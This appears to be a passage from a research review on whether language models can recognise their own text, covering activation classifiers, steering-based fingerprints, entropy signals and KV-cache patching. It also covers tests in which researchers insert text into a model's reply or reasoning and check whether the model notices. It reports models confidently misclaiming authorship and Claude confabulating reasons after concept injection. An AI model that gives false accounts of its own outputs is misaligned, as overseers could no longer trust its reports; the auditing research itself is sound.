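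A classifier on the activations performs even better in *LLM Self-Recognition*, but the comparison there is easier. The researchers used 8,192 BBC news articles with human-written summaries and had four small models summarise the same articles in one or two sentences. They told the models to write in a neutral, journalistic tone without a preface or bullet points, so that their summaries would look like the human ones. For each model, they averaged the activations over all the tokens it read and trained a linear classifier to separate the model's own summaries from the human ones, keeping a fifth of the data for testing.

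For comparison, they scored the same summaries by perplexity. The table gives AUROC in percent, so 50 is chance.

| Model | Classifier, summary alone | Perplexity, summary alone | Classifier, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.58 | 52.27 | 99.82 | 97.07 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.03 | 47.49 | 99.96 | 99.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.16 | 47.86 | 99.99 | 99.19 |
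| Ministral-3-8B | 99.99 | 32.33 | 100 | 99.71 |

When the article and instructions are in the context, perplexity works almost as well as the classifier, so the activations add little. When they are removed, the classifier loses at most about one point, but perplexity drops to near chance for the Llama models and well below chance for Ministral, which assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own. The researchers suspect that some of the BBC texts were in Ministral's training data. Perplexity may do badly for the other models because a summary's names and events are hard to predict without the article, whoever wrote it.

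Simple differences in format do not explain this result. Human summaries averaged 25.7 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B's averaged 27.1, though Ministral's were much longer, at 44. In a stricter check on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed capital letters and punctuation and kept only the 10% of pairs closest in length. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. A classifier trained on one news topic, such as technology, also worked on the others, with an AUROC of at least 99.49.

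The signal may still be fairly shallow. Performance was nearly the same at every layer except the earliest, and even there the Llama models had an AUROC of about 97 on the summary alone. At that layer a model has barely begun to combine words into phrases, so averaging its activations over a summary gives roughly a record of which words the summary contains. A classifier can use this record without anything that would ordinarily count as recognition.

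### Own text or machine text?

A classifier that separates a model's texts from human ones may have learned how that model writes, or only how language models write in general. Its score in the test above would be the same in either case, so researchers have to give it texts by another model to find out which it learned.

The researchers kept each classifier fixed and replaced the model's own summaries with those of a different model. The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate when the machine summaries were Llama's own and 98.65% accurate when they were Ministral's. If half the summaries in the test were human-written, it must have put at least 97% of Ministral's summaries in the class it had learned for Llama's. The classifier detects machine text very well, but it would wrongly attribute nearly all of Ministral's summaries to Llama if it were used to test whether Llama wrote them.

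The classifier for Ministral was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's summaries to 80.9% on those by Llama-3.1-8B. If we again assume that half the test summaries were human-written, and that it still classified nearly all of those correctly, it labelled about three in five of Llama's summaries as Ministral's. *LLM Self-Recognition* describes the traces in the activations as specific to each model and only partly shared. That fits Ministral's results, but Llama's classifiers seem to rely almost entirely on what the models share.

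Zhou and colleagues' results are more useful on this point because they trained their classifiers to separate two models directly. The classifiers told Qwen's text from human text with 99.5% accuracy, but from Llama's with only 65.7%. Qwen's subspace was also farther from the human one (0.80, on a measure of the angles between subspaces) than from ChatGPT's (0.70) or DeepSeek's (0.66), and the accuracies followed the same order.

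Two other findings suggest that the activations contain more than a general contrast between people and machines. A classifier based only on the regions of the activations occupied by the model's own texts and ChatGPT's could also distinguish the model's texts from those of models it had not seen. The authorship question also seemed to affect the activations. When Qwen only read the texts, its activations formed separate clusters for its own, human and ChatGPT texts. When it was also answering the question, the boundary around its own texts became sharper, while human and ChatGPT texts became harder to tell apart. We would expect this if the model sorted texts into "mine" and "not mine" when asked. But the evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the activations, which can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

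### Adding a fingerprint while the model writes

Two identical copies of a model have the same natural style, so that style can't distinguish them. *LLM Self-Recognition* gives each copy an artificial style instead. While a copy writes, the researchers steer it by adding 5 × v, where v is a fixed random vector, to its activations at a middle layer at every token. They set 99.7% of the numbers in v to zero, so in a list of 4,096 activations only about 12 change. This slightly alters the copy's word choices. When an unaltered copy later reads the text, its activations lean toward v, and a classifier can use this to identify the writer's vector.

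For Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network judged each token separately, and the majority vote correctly identified which of two vectors had shaped the text in 99.1% of cases. Choosing the vector that the activations resembled more, with no training, was right for 84.6% of texts. The first few tokens carried almost no signal, so the method needs more than a few tokens of text. Accuracy was also lower for smaller models and fell as the number of possible vectors grew.

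The researchers then had another model paraphrase the texts heavily, changing the vocabulary and the order of ideas. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 89.3% for the trained network and from 84.6% to 77.8% for the simple comparison. Most of the fingerprint therefore survives rewording that would defeat a search for exact phrases. But paraphrasing can also make human text look enough like machine writing to mislead the detector. In a separate test of whether a text was human or carried a fingerprint, accuracy dropped when the researchers paraphrased the human texts as well.

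The fingerprint lowers the model's score on a standard test of general knowledge, by at most 2% for the Llama models and about 6% for Ministral. The vector and the layer must also stay secret, because anyone who learned them could forge the mark. And a detector for one family of models doesn't carry over to another. The researchers trained a detector on texts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it still worked fairly well on texts by the base version of that model, but its accuracy was close to chance on Ministral's.

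An operator who controls the model from the start can use this method to show that a particular copy probably wrote a text. The method does not work for texts the model wrote before the operator introduced the fingerprint. It also may not improve the model's own authorship claims, because a separate classifier reads the fingerprint and the model may not use it, just as it does not use the natural evidence.

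### False claims made with confidence

Neither study tests whether a classifier can separate true from false claims when the model is confident in both. Zhou and colleagues scored the words each model printed and did not sort them by probability, while *LLM Self-Recognition* compares its classifier with perplexity, not with the model's claims. Still, a high enough accuracy over all texts limits how badly a classifier can do on any large part of them. If it is wrong about a share e of all texts, and the model confidently claims a share q, then

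accuracy among confident claims ≥ 1 − e/q

For Qwen against human text, e is 0.005. If Qwen confidently claimed half of the texts, the classifier would be right on at least 99% of those claims, and if Qwen claimed only a twentieth, on at least 90%. For Qwen against Llama, e is 0.343. If Qwen again claimed half of the texts, the same formula guarantees an accuracy of only 31%, which is worse than a coin toss.

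So the classifier would very probably catch Qwen's false claims to have written human answers of this kind. But these may not be the most important false claims. When G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about summaries written by people, the probability that it would claim authorship was close to zero. It made its confident mistakes on text by similar models, including its own base version.

A classifier that has learned only to detect machine text would miss these mistakes. Suppose a model confidently claims to have written 300 of its own texts and 100 by other chatbots, so that 75% of its claims are true. A machine-text detector that accepts 98% of the model's own texts and 97% of the others would leave 294 true claims and 97 false ones, still 75% true. A detector with Qwen's accuracy against Llama, and equal error rates on both groups of texts, would leave about 197 true claims and 34 false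 ones, or 85% true.

Even that improvement depends on the classifier being as accurate on the claimed texts as on the rest. This is plausible for Qwen because its answers are poor, and it may claim texts for reasons unrelated to their author, such as their length. If a model is better at recognising its own writing, the mistakes it does make could be harder for the classifier to detect.

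## Surprise and entropy as signs of the model's own text

A trained classifier can use any difference between two sets of texts, including differences that have little to do with how a particular model writes. Surprise and entropy are more closely tied to the model's own writing, because both come from its predictions. Surprise measures how improbable the model found the token it has just read, and entropy measures how uncertain it is about the next one:

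surprise = −log P(token)

entropy = −sum over all tokens i of P(token i) × log P(token i)

Surprise and entropy are measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.90, "sofa" 0.08 and "roof" 0.02. The entropy of this distribution is 0.375 nats. The surprise is 0.11 nats if the next word is "mat" and 3.91 nats if it is "roof".

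Entropy is the average surprise the model should expect if the next token is drawn from its own probabilities. If the model wrote a long text at a temperature of 1 and reads it in its original context, average surprise should therefore be about equal to average entropy. Another author's text usually has a higher surprise than entropy, but not always. An author who always wrote "mat" would produce a surprise of only 0.11 each time, well below the entropy of 0.375. Low surprise therefore shows that a text is predictable for the model, but doesn't establish that the model wrote it.

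### Lower entropy on the model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey's main result is that chat-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own output than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. An entropy of 0.02 means the model is almost certain of the next token, as when one token has a probability of 99.7% and another has 0.3%. An entropy of 1.74 is equivalent to an even choice among nearly six tokens.

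That comparison changes much more than the author, because a chat reply and a web page also differ in subject and style, and only the reply had conversation headers. In a better-controlled experiment, five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. This can't be explained by one model's answers being easier to predict, because every model would then have had the lowest entropy on those same answers. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance of all five models having the lowest entropy on their own answers would be 1 in 3,125.

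The gap in this experiment was much smaller than the headline figure. Among models of about 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on a model's own text than on other models' text. The result did not depend on the usual assistant style. When the researchers told all five models to write and read as pirates, or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

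For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the gap was largest when the answers were in the model's own turn, but it remained when they were in the user's turn or had no chat headers. This matters for authorship claims because a user who asks about a text usually quotes it in the user's turn.

### Size and training

The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters, some of which had slightly higher entropy on their own text. It grew steadily across models with about 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters. Evidence from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to a large one.

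The base version of Llama-3.1-70B did not show the effect when it read the same answers. But the chat version had written those answers, so the comparison doesn't show how the base model would react to its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested that on a different model, OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Each copy read its own text and text by the five chat models.

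| Stage of training | Text in the model's own turn | Text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After training on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers (DPO) | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | Lower, with a slightly larger gap | Lower, with a larger gap |

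An auditor who treated low entropy as a sign of authorship would have been misled by the second copy, because entropy would have indicated the wrong author for any text quoted by a user. It is also unclear why supervised fine-tuning and DPO were enough to produce the effect, since neither requires a model to learn from text it has just written. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which training makes the model more confident in its own turn, so it writes more tokens that it finds unsurprising, and reading those tokens lowers its entropy further. They have not tested this explanation.

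### How surprise changes entropy

For the feedback loop to work, an unsurprising token has to lower the model's uncertainty about what follows. To measure this, Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added one token and recorded how entropy changed. They repeated this with 20 different tokens, from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. If H is the entropy before the token and S is the token's surprise, the results roughly followed a straight line:

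change in H / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

Suppose a is 0.2, the entropy is 0.5 nats and the added token has a surprise of 1.5 nats. The surprise exceeds the entropy by 1 nat, or twice the entropy, which adds 0.2 × 2, or 40%, to the entropy. If β is zero, the entropy therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.7 nats, but if β is −0.5, it falls to 0.45 nats despite the surprising token.

These invented values illustrate the main finding. The slope a was similar for the chat model in conversations, the chat model on web text and the base model on web text. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in conversations. Surprise therefore affects the chat and base models in much the same way, and conversations lower entropy overall. But all the conversational measurements came from the first token of a reply, so part of the drop may be specific to that position.

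The researchers then looked for surprise in the activations by sorting those at layer 21 by the surprise of the incoming token, dividing them into bins and averaging each bin. The averages formed a curve from low to high surprise, and a similar curve appeared for entropy. To test whether the model uses these patterns, they steered the activations towards different points on each curve.

Steering towards high surprise raised the model's entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly as much as the distance between the points. Steering along the entropy curve over a range of 0.93 nats moved the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in conversations and 0.06 on web text. The tests covered different layers (0 to 39 for surprise and 4 to 20 for entropy), so they are not perfectly matched. Still, the model's activations seem to contain a readable record of its uncertainty that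 has little effect on that uncertainty, while the record of surprise does affect it.

None of this requires the model to identify the author, since a predictable token lowers entropy whoever wrote it. Another result comes closer to a signal of who wrote the text. The same chat model read conversations in which the assistant's turns were either its own or written by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The directions that represented surprise and entropy in its activations were nearly perpendicular between the two cases. A probe might therefore be able to distinguish a model's own text by how the activations represent surprise, even when the amount of surprise is the same. However, the smaller model's replies may also have differed in quality, and the directions are averages over many tokens, so it is unknown whether a single text would show the difference.

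### Which texts the model claims

These experiments measured how the model reacts to text without asking it who the author was. G. asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that question for about 30 one-sentence summaries of each kind and recorded P(Me), the probability the model gave the answer "Me".

| Text | Did the model write it? | Average P(Me) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own summaries, at temperatures up to 1 | Yes | 0.85 to 0.88 |
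| Its own summaries, written as a librarian | Yes | 0.89 |
| Its own summaries, written as a pirate | Yes | 0.05 |
| Summaries by its base version | No | About as high as for its own |
| Summaries by people | No | Near zero |
| Famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence | No | Near zero |

The average was 0.16 in a second set of 20 human summaries, so the model rejected human writing slightly less firmly than "near zero" suggests. It also rejected much of its own writing at temperatures of 2.5 and above.

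In this test, the more a text resembles the model's usual assistant style, the more often the model claims to have written it. This resemblance is a good guide to authorship when the other candidates are people, but elsewhere it leads to both false denials and false claims. The model denied writing the summaries it had written as a pirate and claimed summaries written by its base version.

### Why famous texts matter

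The model has probably seen the Declaration of Independence many times in training. It finds such texts predictable and reads them with very low entropy, yet it correctly denies having written them. G. concludes that neither low surprise nor low entropy can be the only cause of the model's authorship claims.

The result is consistent with surprise being one of several causes. The model may also answer "no" to a famous text because it knows who wrote it. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was good at identifying famous authors from short extracts, and that this ability seemed to share some internal mechanisms with self-recognition, including the layers and token positions where the answer appeared. Such knowledge also helps newer models identify authors. Desai and colleagues had models rate how familiar they were with different writers. Among Reddit accounts with similar posting activity,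 Claude Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it had rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

So the model might tend to claim predictable text as its own unless it recognises it as someone else's work. A fairer test of surprise would use highly predictable text with no known author, such as a standard legal notice or the instructions on a form. If the model also denied writing those, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't rely on surprise to judge authorship.

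Another explanation for the denials is that the model compares how predictable a text is for different authors, and a famous text is no more predictable for the assistant than for the others.

### Personas and the likelihood ratio

To look for such a comparison, G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write summaries under 22 personas, including a professor, a dragon and Shakespeare. The model then judged all the summaries under each persona and as the plain assistant. It claimed a persona's summaries most strongly when judging as that same persona, with an average P(Me) of 0.78. Personas close to the assistant, such as the librarian and the professor, also tended to claim each other's work, as did distinctive ones such as the pirate and the wizard. Personas in one group rarely claimed work from the other group.

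For the plain assistant, one comparison predicted the claims well:

entropy gap = assistant's entropy on the text − writing persona's entropy on the same text

The assistant tends to disown text that another persona would have found much easier to predict, and it claimed the text less as this gap grew (r = −0.81 across the 22 personas). P(Me) also fell with the distance between the persona's activations and the assistant's (r = −0.88).

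The same formula failed for distinctive personas. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For these personas, claims depended more on how far the judging persona's entropy fell below the assistant's entropy, regardless of who had written the text. G. also tried replacing the assistant in this formula with each of the 22 personas. For seven of the eight most distinctive judges, the assistant was among the three best of the 23 references.

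G. offers an explanation and labels it speculative. The model may be running an implicit likelihood-ratio test between two possible authors:

log P(text | persona that is judging) − log P(text | assistant)

If the pirate persona would write a phrase with a probability of 0.02 and the assistant with 0.0001, the phrase is 200 times as likely under the pirate, so it is strong evidence for "Me". A memorised line with a probability of 0.9 under both is not evidence either way. The assistant would be the natural comparison because a persona prompt seems to work by shifting the activations away from the assistant's usual state. The model could estimate what the assistant would have written by undoing that shift, but it has no comparable way to estimate what a third persona would have written.

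This reading is weakest when the model judges as the ordinary assistant, which is the case that matters most to an auditor. The assistant is then compared with itself, so the difference is always zero. G. tried the base model as another reference that might explain the claims of assistant-like personas, but it ranked only between 11th and 19th. The entropy gap did predict the ordinary assistant's claims, but calculating it requires knowing which persona wrote the text, which is what the model is supposed to work out. The evidence is also correlational, as G. acknowledges, and entropy is only a rough proxy for the probability of the words written.

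### Steering the claims

G. also changed the activations directly by adding a steering direction, derived from the main way the activations vary with the model's upcoming entropy. G. added it across layers 0 to 28 of 80 while the model judged 20 of its own summaries and 20 written by people. Without steering, P(Me) was 0.85 for the model's own summaries and 0.16 for the human ones.

A strong push towards low entropy at every token raised P(Me) to about 0.99 for both groups, and a strong push the other way lowered it to about 0.05 for both. The direction can therefore make the model claim or deny authorship, but at either extreme the answer no longer depends on who wrote the text, as should happen with a claim signal. Tampering with a source signal that the model read correctly would also change its answers, so the experiment doesn't rule out a source signal. But it provides no evidence that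 the direction normally tracks who wrote the text.

Surprisingly, the push worked when G. steered only the tokens before the summary, which contain the instructions and no evidence about the author. Pushing these tokens towards low entropy raised P(Me) for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71 and left P(Me) for the model's own summaries roughly unchanged. When G. steered only the summary, steering never made the model claim the human text, and P(Me) for its own text fell to about 0.06 in both directions. This fall may be because a strong push in either direction damages the model's reading of the text, so that nothing looks like its own writing. Equally strong pushes in random directions would help test this.

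About 90% of the full effect remained when G. kept only the part of the direction that matched a running average of entropy over earlier tokens. The model may therefore track roughly how predictable the context has been and use that when it answers. If so, incidental details such as the wording of the instructions could make it more likely to claim that it wrote a text.

Without intervention, the signals were much less informative. Across 100 summaries by the model and by people, the best single probe, which read a running average of surprise at layer 15, had a correlation of 0.58 with P(Me) and so accounted for about a third of its variation. G. infers that the model combines several overlapping signals. The probes were compared with the model's answer, not with the true author.

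### The conflict over perplexity

Perplexity is average surprise on a different scale, and earlier studies disagree about its role. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had models judge pairs of chatbot replies, sorted the pairs by their difference in perplexity, and compared the models' choices with people's. Five of the six models clearly favoured the reply with lower perplexity, and four of those five did so more strongly than people. For four of the six, this preference was about the same whether or not one of the replies was the judge's own. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that a judge may favour its own writing simply because that writing is familiar.

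Ackerman and Panickssery, by contrast, found that perplexity barely affected which texts Llama-3-8B-Instruct claimed to have written. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that both results could be right because models have two separate mechanisms. One reacts to familiar text even when the model isn't asked who wrote it, and is reflected in entropy, while the other produces an explicit answer. As evidence, they found that when the model reported whether someone had prefilled its reply, it used information outside the directions for surprise and entropy.

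That evidence concerns text in the model's own reply, where the model can attend to the request, so it may not apply to a quoted summary. G.'s steering results also count against a complete separation, since a direction built from entropy changed the model's explicit claims about quoted text. The earlier studies may not conflict, because a judge can prefer fluent, familiar text without identifying it as its own. The difference in model size could also matter, because the entropy effect was much weaker in 8-billion-parameter models than in 70-billion-parameter models.

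### Confident claims on the base model's text

The hardest case for surprise and entropy is the base model's summaries, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct claims about as confidently as its own. G. suggests that the Instruct model treats them as text it could have written. In a test with equal numbers of summaries from the two models, about half of the Instruct model's claims would be true.

Average surprise would probably not help much. Ackerman and Panickssery measured the perplexity of texts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by its base model. Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have identified the chat model's writing in only 46% to 56% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On the two datasets where they compared the chat model with Claude 2, the same rule would have been right for 71% and 88% of pairs. They note that the base model's output can be degenerate, and such repetitive text is easy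 to predict, which may have lowered its perplexity. The result comes from a smaller and older model than the one G. tested, but it suggests that a base model's text can be just as predictable to a chat model as the chat model's own.

Entropy has not had the same test. The five-model comparison used only text from chat models, so it didn't test how a chat model's entropy responds to text by its base version. For text by other chat models, the gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats could be useful, depending on how much entropy varies between texts. Suppose the average gap is 0.2 nats and entropy is normally distributed in each group. Entropy would then separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.76 if the standard deviation within each group is also 0.2 nats, but only 0.64 if it is 0.4 nats.

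Either figure could be smaller among confident claims, because the texts by others that the plain assistant confidently claims to have written probably have some of the smallest entropy gaps.

A direct comparison between the two versions seems more promising. An auditor with access to both could calculate

log P(text | chat version) − log P(text | base version)

If the chat version's surprise is lower by an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 30-token summary is e³, or about 20, times as likely under the chat version. This ratio corrects for text that both models predict easily. *LLM Self-Recognition* describes an existing detector of machine text that also compares two closely related models, which helps correct for the effects of prompt and topic. The auditor would also need the original article and instructions, because perplexity is a poor guide to who wrote a summary without them.

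The chat model's activations may not contain this ratio in a usable form. The ratio depends on the base version's probabilities as well as the chat version's, and G. found no sign that the chat model compares the two when deciding whether to claim a text. The lack of such a comparison would explain why it so readily claims the base model's summaries.

It is also unclear how many other models make such confident distinctions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct separated its own sentences from people's with about 90% accuracy, but the five commercial models that Barkhordar and Thapa tested on single pieces of code hardly distinguished their own work from other models'. Only two of the 15 results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The two studies' results are compatible because one compared a model's one-sentence summaries with people's, while the other compared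 code written by different models. Running the same comparison on newer models would show whether they also confidently claim text written by closely related models.

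## Comparing a text with the model's earlier intention

Surprise and entropy show how predictable a text is for the model. When the text is in the model's own turn, the model may have more evidence about whether it wrote the text, because the request that led to it comes just before. While reading a request to name a food, for example, a model computes activations that may already favour "pizza". If a user later asks whether the model meant to say "pizza", it could compare the reply with those earlier activations.

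A language model can use information from earlier tokens because it stores part of what it computed for them. At each layer, it turns every token's activations into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. The keys determine how much later tokens draw on each earlier one, and the values supply the information. Researchers can alter the cache without changing the text of the conversation, then check whether the model's answer changes.

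Researchers call a stored leaning towards a particular reply an intention or a plan. An intention reflects only what the model was likely to say. It can't indicate who supplied the reply, since identical tokens produce identical activations. Suppose a model answers "pizza" to 80% of requests to name a food and "sushi" to the rest, and its stored intention contains only pizza. If the model compared replies with that intention perfectly, it would disown every "sushi" it wrote and accept "pizza" from anyone.

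### An odd word in Claude's turn

Lindsey tested whether Claude models make such a comparison. Each model read a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and a request to name the word it thought about. Lindsey filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually called it an accident. They were right, but this is little evidence that they checked an earlier intention, because any reader can see that "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting.

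The models could have reached that answer either by working out afresh how they would have responded to the sentence or by looking up the prediction they had already made. Lindsey changed the earlier activations to test whether they affected the answer.

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. The result is a concept vector for bread.
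2. Lindsey added this vector to the activations on the sentence, which comes before the inserted reply. This technique is known as concept injection.
3. The text of the conversation stayed the same, and Lindsey again asked whether the model had meant to say "bread".

After the injection, Claude was more likely to say that it had meant the word. In the "bread" example, Claude Opus 4.1 made up a reason why the word had come to mind, then backed away from it because it was so strange. In another example, the made-up reason was plausible, and Claude stated it confidently.

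Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and measured how often each model disowned the inserted word. Another Claude model judged the replies. It counted a reply as an acceptance if the model first claimed the word and then backed away from the claim, so some recorded acceptances were half-hearted.

Lindsey ran several controls to narrow down the cause. The first was to inject the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the concept had to match the reply. Another was to inject the matching vector after the reply, on the words of the follow-up question. This did not produce a similar effect, so a model doesn't accept "bread" merely because something makes it think of bread while it answers. Lindsey also measured how often the model could still copy the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

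Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest drop in denials, and many of the other Claude models showed a smaller one. For each model, Lindsey took the largest drop across the layers and injection strengths tried, relative to the lower of two baselines (no injection and an unrelated word). Using the lower baseline is cautious, but the best of many settings can show a drop by chance, particularly with 50 trials, so the small drops are less convincing than the large ones.

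In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the layers. Injecting at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, which had worked best in two other introspection experiments, had no effect here. Lindsey suggests that a separate mechanism checks consistency by using attention to compare the reply with the output that the earlier activations had favoured.

But the injection may have changed more than an intention. Adding "bread" to the activations on a sentence could also make the sentence seem partly about bread, and a model that worked out its answer afresh from this altered reading would accept the word too. The copying test checks whether the original words are still available, but not whether they have gained a new association. Lindsey describes the two strategies as ends of a spectrum, since a model can draw on anything from the raw words to a nearly finished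 prediction. Wherever Claude falls on that spectrum, its claim depended on stored activations that a researcher had changed.

### A topic chosen before the first word

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for intentions that span a whole reply. They wrote eight pairs of requests, each with an open version, such as "Think of a food", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis". Both versions also asked the model to explain why the topic was interesting. The other pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

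They first sampled 50 replies to each open request from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from its base version. In all eight domains, the chat model's replies covered fewer topics, and more of them were about the most common one. We would expect this if the chat model chooses a topic while it reads the request, but it could also choose one only when it reaches the word that names it.

They then inserted openings that did not fit the favourite topic, such as "Haggis is", taken from the chat model's own replies to the specific requests. The chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when such an opening followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. (One sentence in the paper gives the reverse order, but that is probably a slip, since the figure caption, section heading, abstract and discussion all match the order given here.) The base model showed the opposite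 pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed a range of possible replies that was otherwise very wide.

The chat model had written every opening, so the extra uncertainty must come from how the opening fitted the request, not from another author's style. Entropy is therefore an unreliable sign of authorship in the model's own turn, since it can rise on words that the model wrote but had not planned to use here.

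### Swapping the stored request

Asvin G. and Lindsey next asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether it had written the start of its reply. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written it instead. The model had to answer the request, examine its answer and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the probability of "prefilled" at the point where the verdict began.

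They changed the stored intention by overwriting the keys and values for the user's request with those from the other request in the pair. This was possible because the two requests had the same number of tokens. The swap, known as patching, worked even when they applied it only after the model had finished its answer. In that case, the answer's wording and stored activations stayed the same, and only the analysis and verdict could change.

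| How the reply began | Verdict with the original request stored | Verdict with the paired request stored |
|---|---|---|
| With a topic the model chose freely | Not prefilled (correct) | Prefilled (wrong) |
| With an inserted opening, such as "Haggis is" | Prefilled (correct) | Not prefilled (wrong) |

The first row shows a false detection. The model had freely chosen a food, but the stored request now pointed to haggis, so the answer no longer matched. Asvin G. and Lindsey tried starting the patch at several moments, and in each of the eight domains at least one of these produced a false detection. Starting at the first generated token worked in five domains, so the result for all eight depends partly on trying several moments.

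The second row covers only the five domains in which a short inserted opening, of 4 to 15 tokens, reliably led the model to report a prefill. Before the patch, the probability of "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. This direction is the more persuasive of the two because a clumsy edit to the cache could easily make a normal answer look suspicious but is less likely to do the reverse.

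The model doesn't mention any such comparison in its explanations. In one unpatched example, it correctly reported a prefill and said that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had told it to look for changes in style, so style was a plausible reason to give. But swapping the stored request reversed verdicts without changing the style of any sentence. The model's explanation therefore probably leaves out much of what led to its verdict, as the shoppers' explanations did in the stocking study.

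The researchers also used the patch to test whether the model's verdict depends on surprise. They took the change that the patched cache makes to what later tokens receive from the request, and split it into one part within the directions that represent surprise and entropy and another at right angles to them. Adding only the first part left the verdict the same as without a patch, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect. The verdict therefore doesn't rely on those particular directions, although the model could still use some other measure of how likely the reply was.

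Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention on the user's tokens and compares it with the content of the reply. The comparison is well supported, but the patch replaced everything stored on those tokens, including the wording of the request, so a model with no plan could behave the same way. If the stored request is "Describe haggis", an answer that begins "Haggis is" fits the request and an answer about pizza doesn't. A cleaner test would keep the request the same and change only the topic the model favoured, for instance by mentioning a different food earlier in the conversation. It would also check that the model could still repeat the request correctly.

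### When the stored evidence is false

In both experiments, the researchers produced wrong answers by altering the stored activations that the model compares with its reply, without disabling the comparison itself. When Claude says after an injection that it meant to say "bread", its claim may come from the same comparison that produces its true claims. A probe that reads the result of that comparison would find a match for both the true and the false claims.

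Such a claim is closer to a mistake than to a confabulation, because something that would normally be evidence led the model to make it. But Claude's story about why "bread" came to mind is confabulated.

An auditor could detect altered activations by running the same conversation through an untouched copy of the model. The words of a conversation determine its activations, so the copy would restore the original intention, which doesn't match "bread". This doesn't help when someone inserts a reply that the model would have given anyway, because that reply does match the original intention.

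### How often models notice inserted text

Single odd words and changed topics are easy to control but unlike most inserted text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used longer passages and tested more models. They built 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven rewordings. They chose trivial subjects because a model that rejects a harmful passage may be refusing the content without noticing that someone else wrote it.

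The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the options. They placed it in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its text had come from elsewhere and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me".

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the passages that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text was, and never disowned its own text. With no false alarms, a detection rate of 35% gives a balanced accuracy of (35% + 100%) / 2, or 67.5%, close to the 67.6% that Wang and colleagues report for Opus 4.5's best case. Four of the eight models tested did no better than chance at telling inserted text from their own.

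On these figures, Opus 4.5's denials are much better evidence than its claims. Suppose it judges 100 of its own replies and 100 inserted ones. At the higher detection rate, it would deny writing 35 replies, all of them inserted. It would claim the other 165, of which 100 (61%) would be its own. At the lower detection rate, 52% of its claims would be true, barely above the 50% it would get by claiming every reply.

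The low rates are partly due to how the researchers asked. Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. Under the most favourable conditions tried, it detected 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. Warning models that text might be inserted also increased detection, but made them more likely to deny writing text that no one had tampered with.

Wang and colleagues also measured resistance, which they define as a model returning to its usual preference after the inserted text, whatever it said about who had written it. Opus 4.5 showed detection without resistance, or resistance without detection, in 32% to 40% of trials. When the inserted text was at the start of its answer, the model denied writing the text but followed its argument in 28% of trials. When the text was in an earlier reply, the model returned to its own preference without denying that it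 had written the text, also in 28% of trials. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

Style seems to matter most for detection, where a model disowns the inserted reasoning, and disagreement with the text for resistance, where it changes course. When another model rewrote the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance did not change consistently. Whether the text opposed the model's preference had a large effect on resistance in every model and a smaller effect on detection.

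In the preference test, the models' answers appear to have depended more on style than on the fit between request and reply, while fit decided the verdict in the patching experiment. The apparent conflict comes from the different evidence available to the models. A single word such as "bread" has almost no style, and Asvin G. and Lindsey took their openings from the model's own writing, so style was nearly useless in both experiments and the models had to rely on fit. The longer passages in the preference test offered both kinds of evidence.

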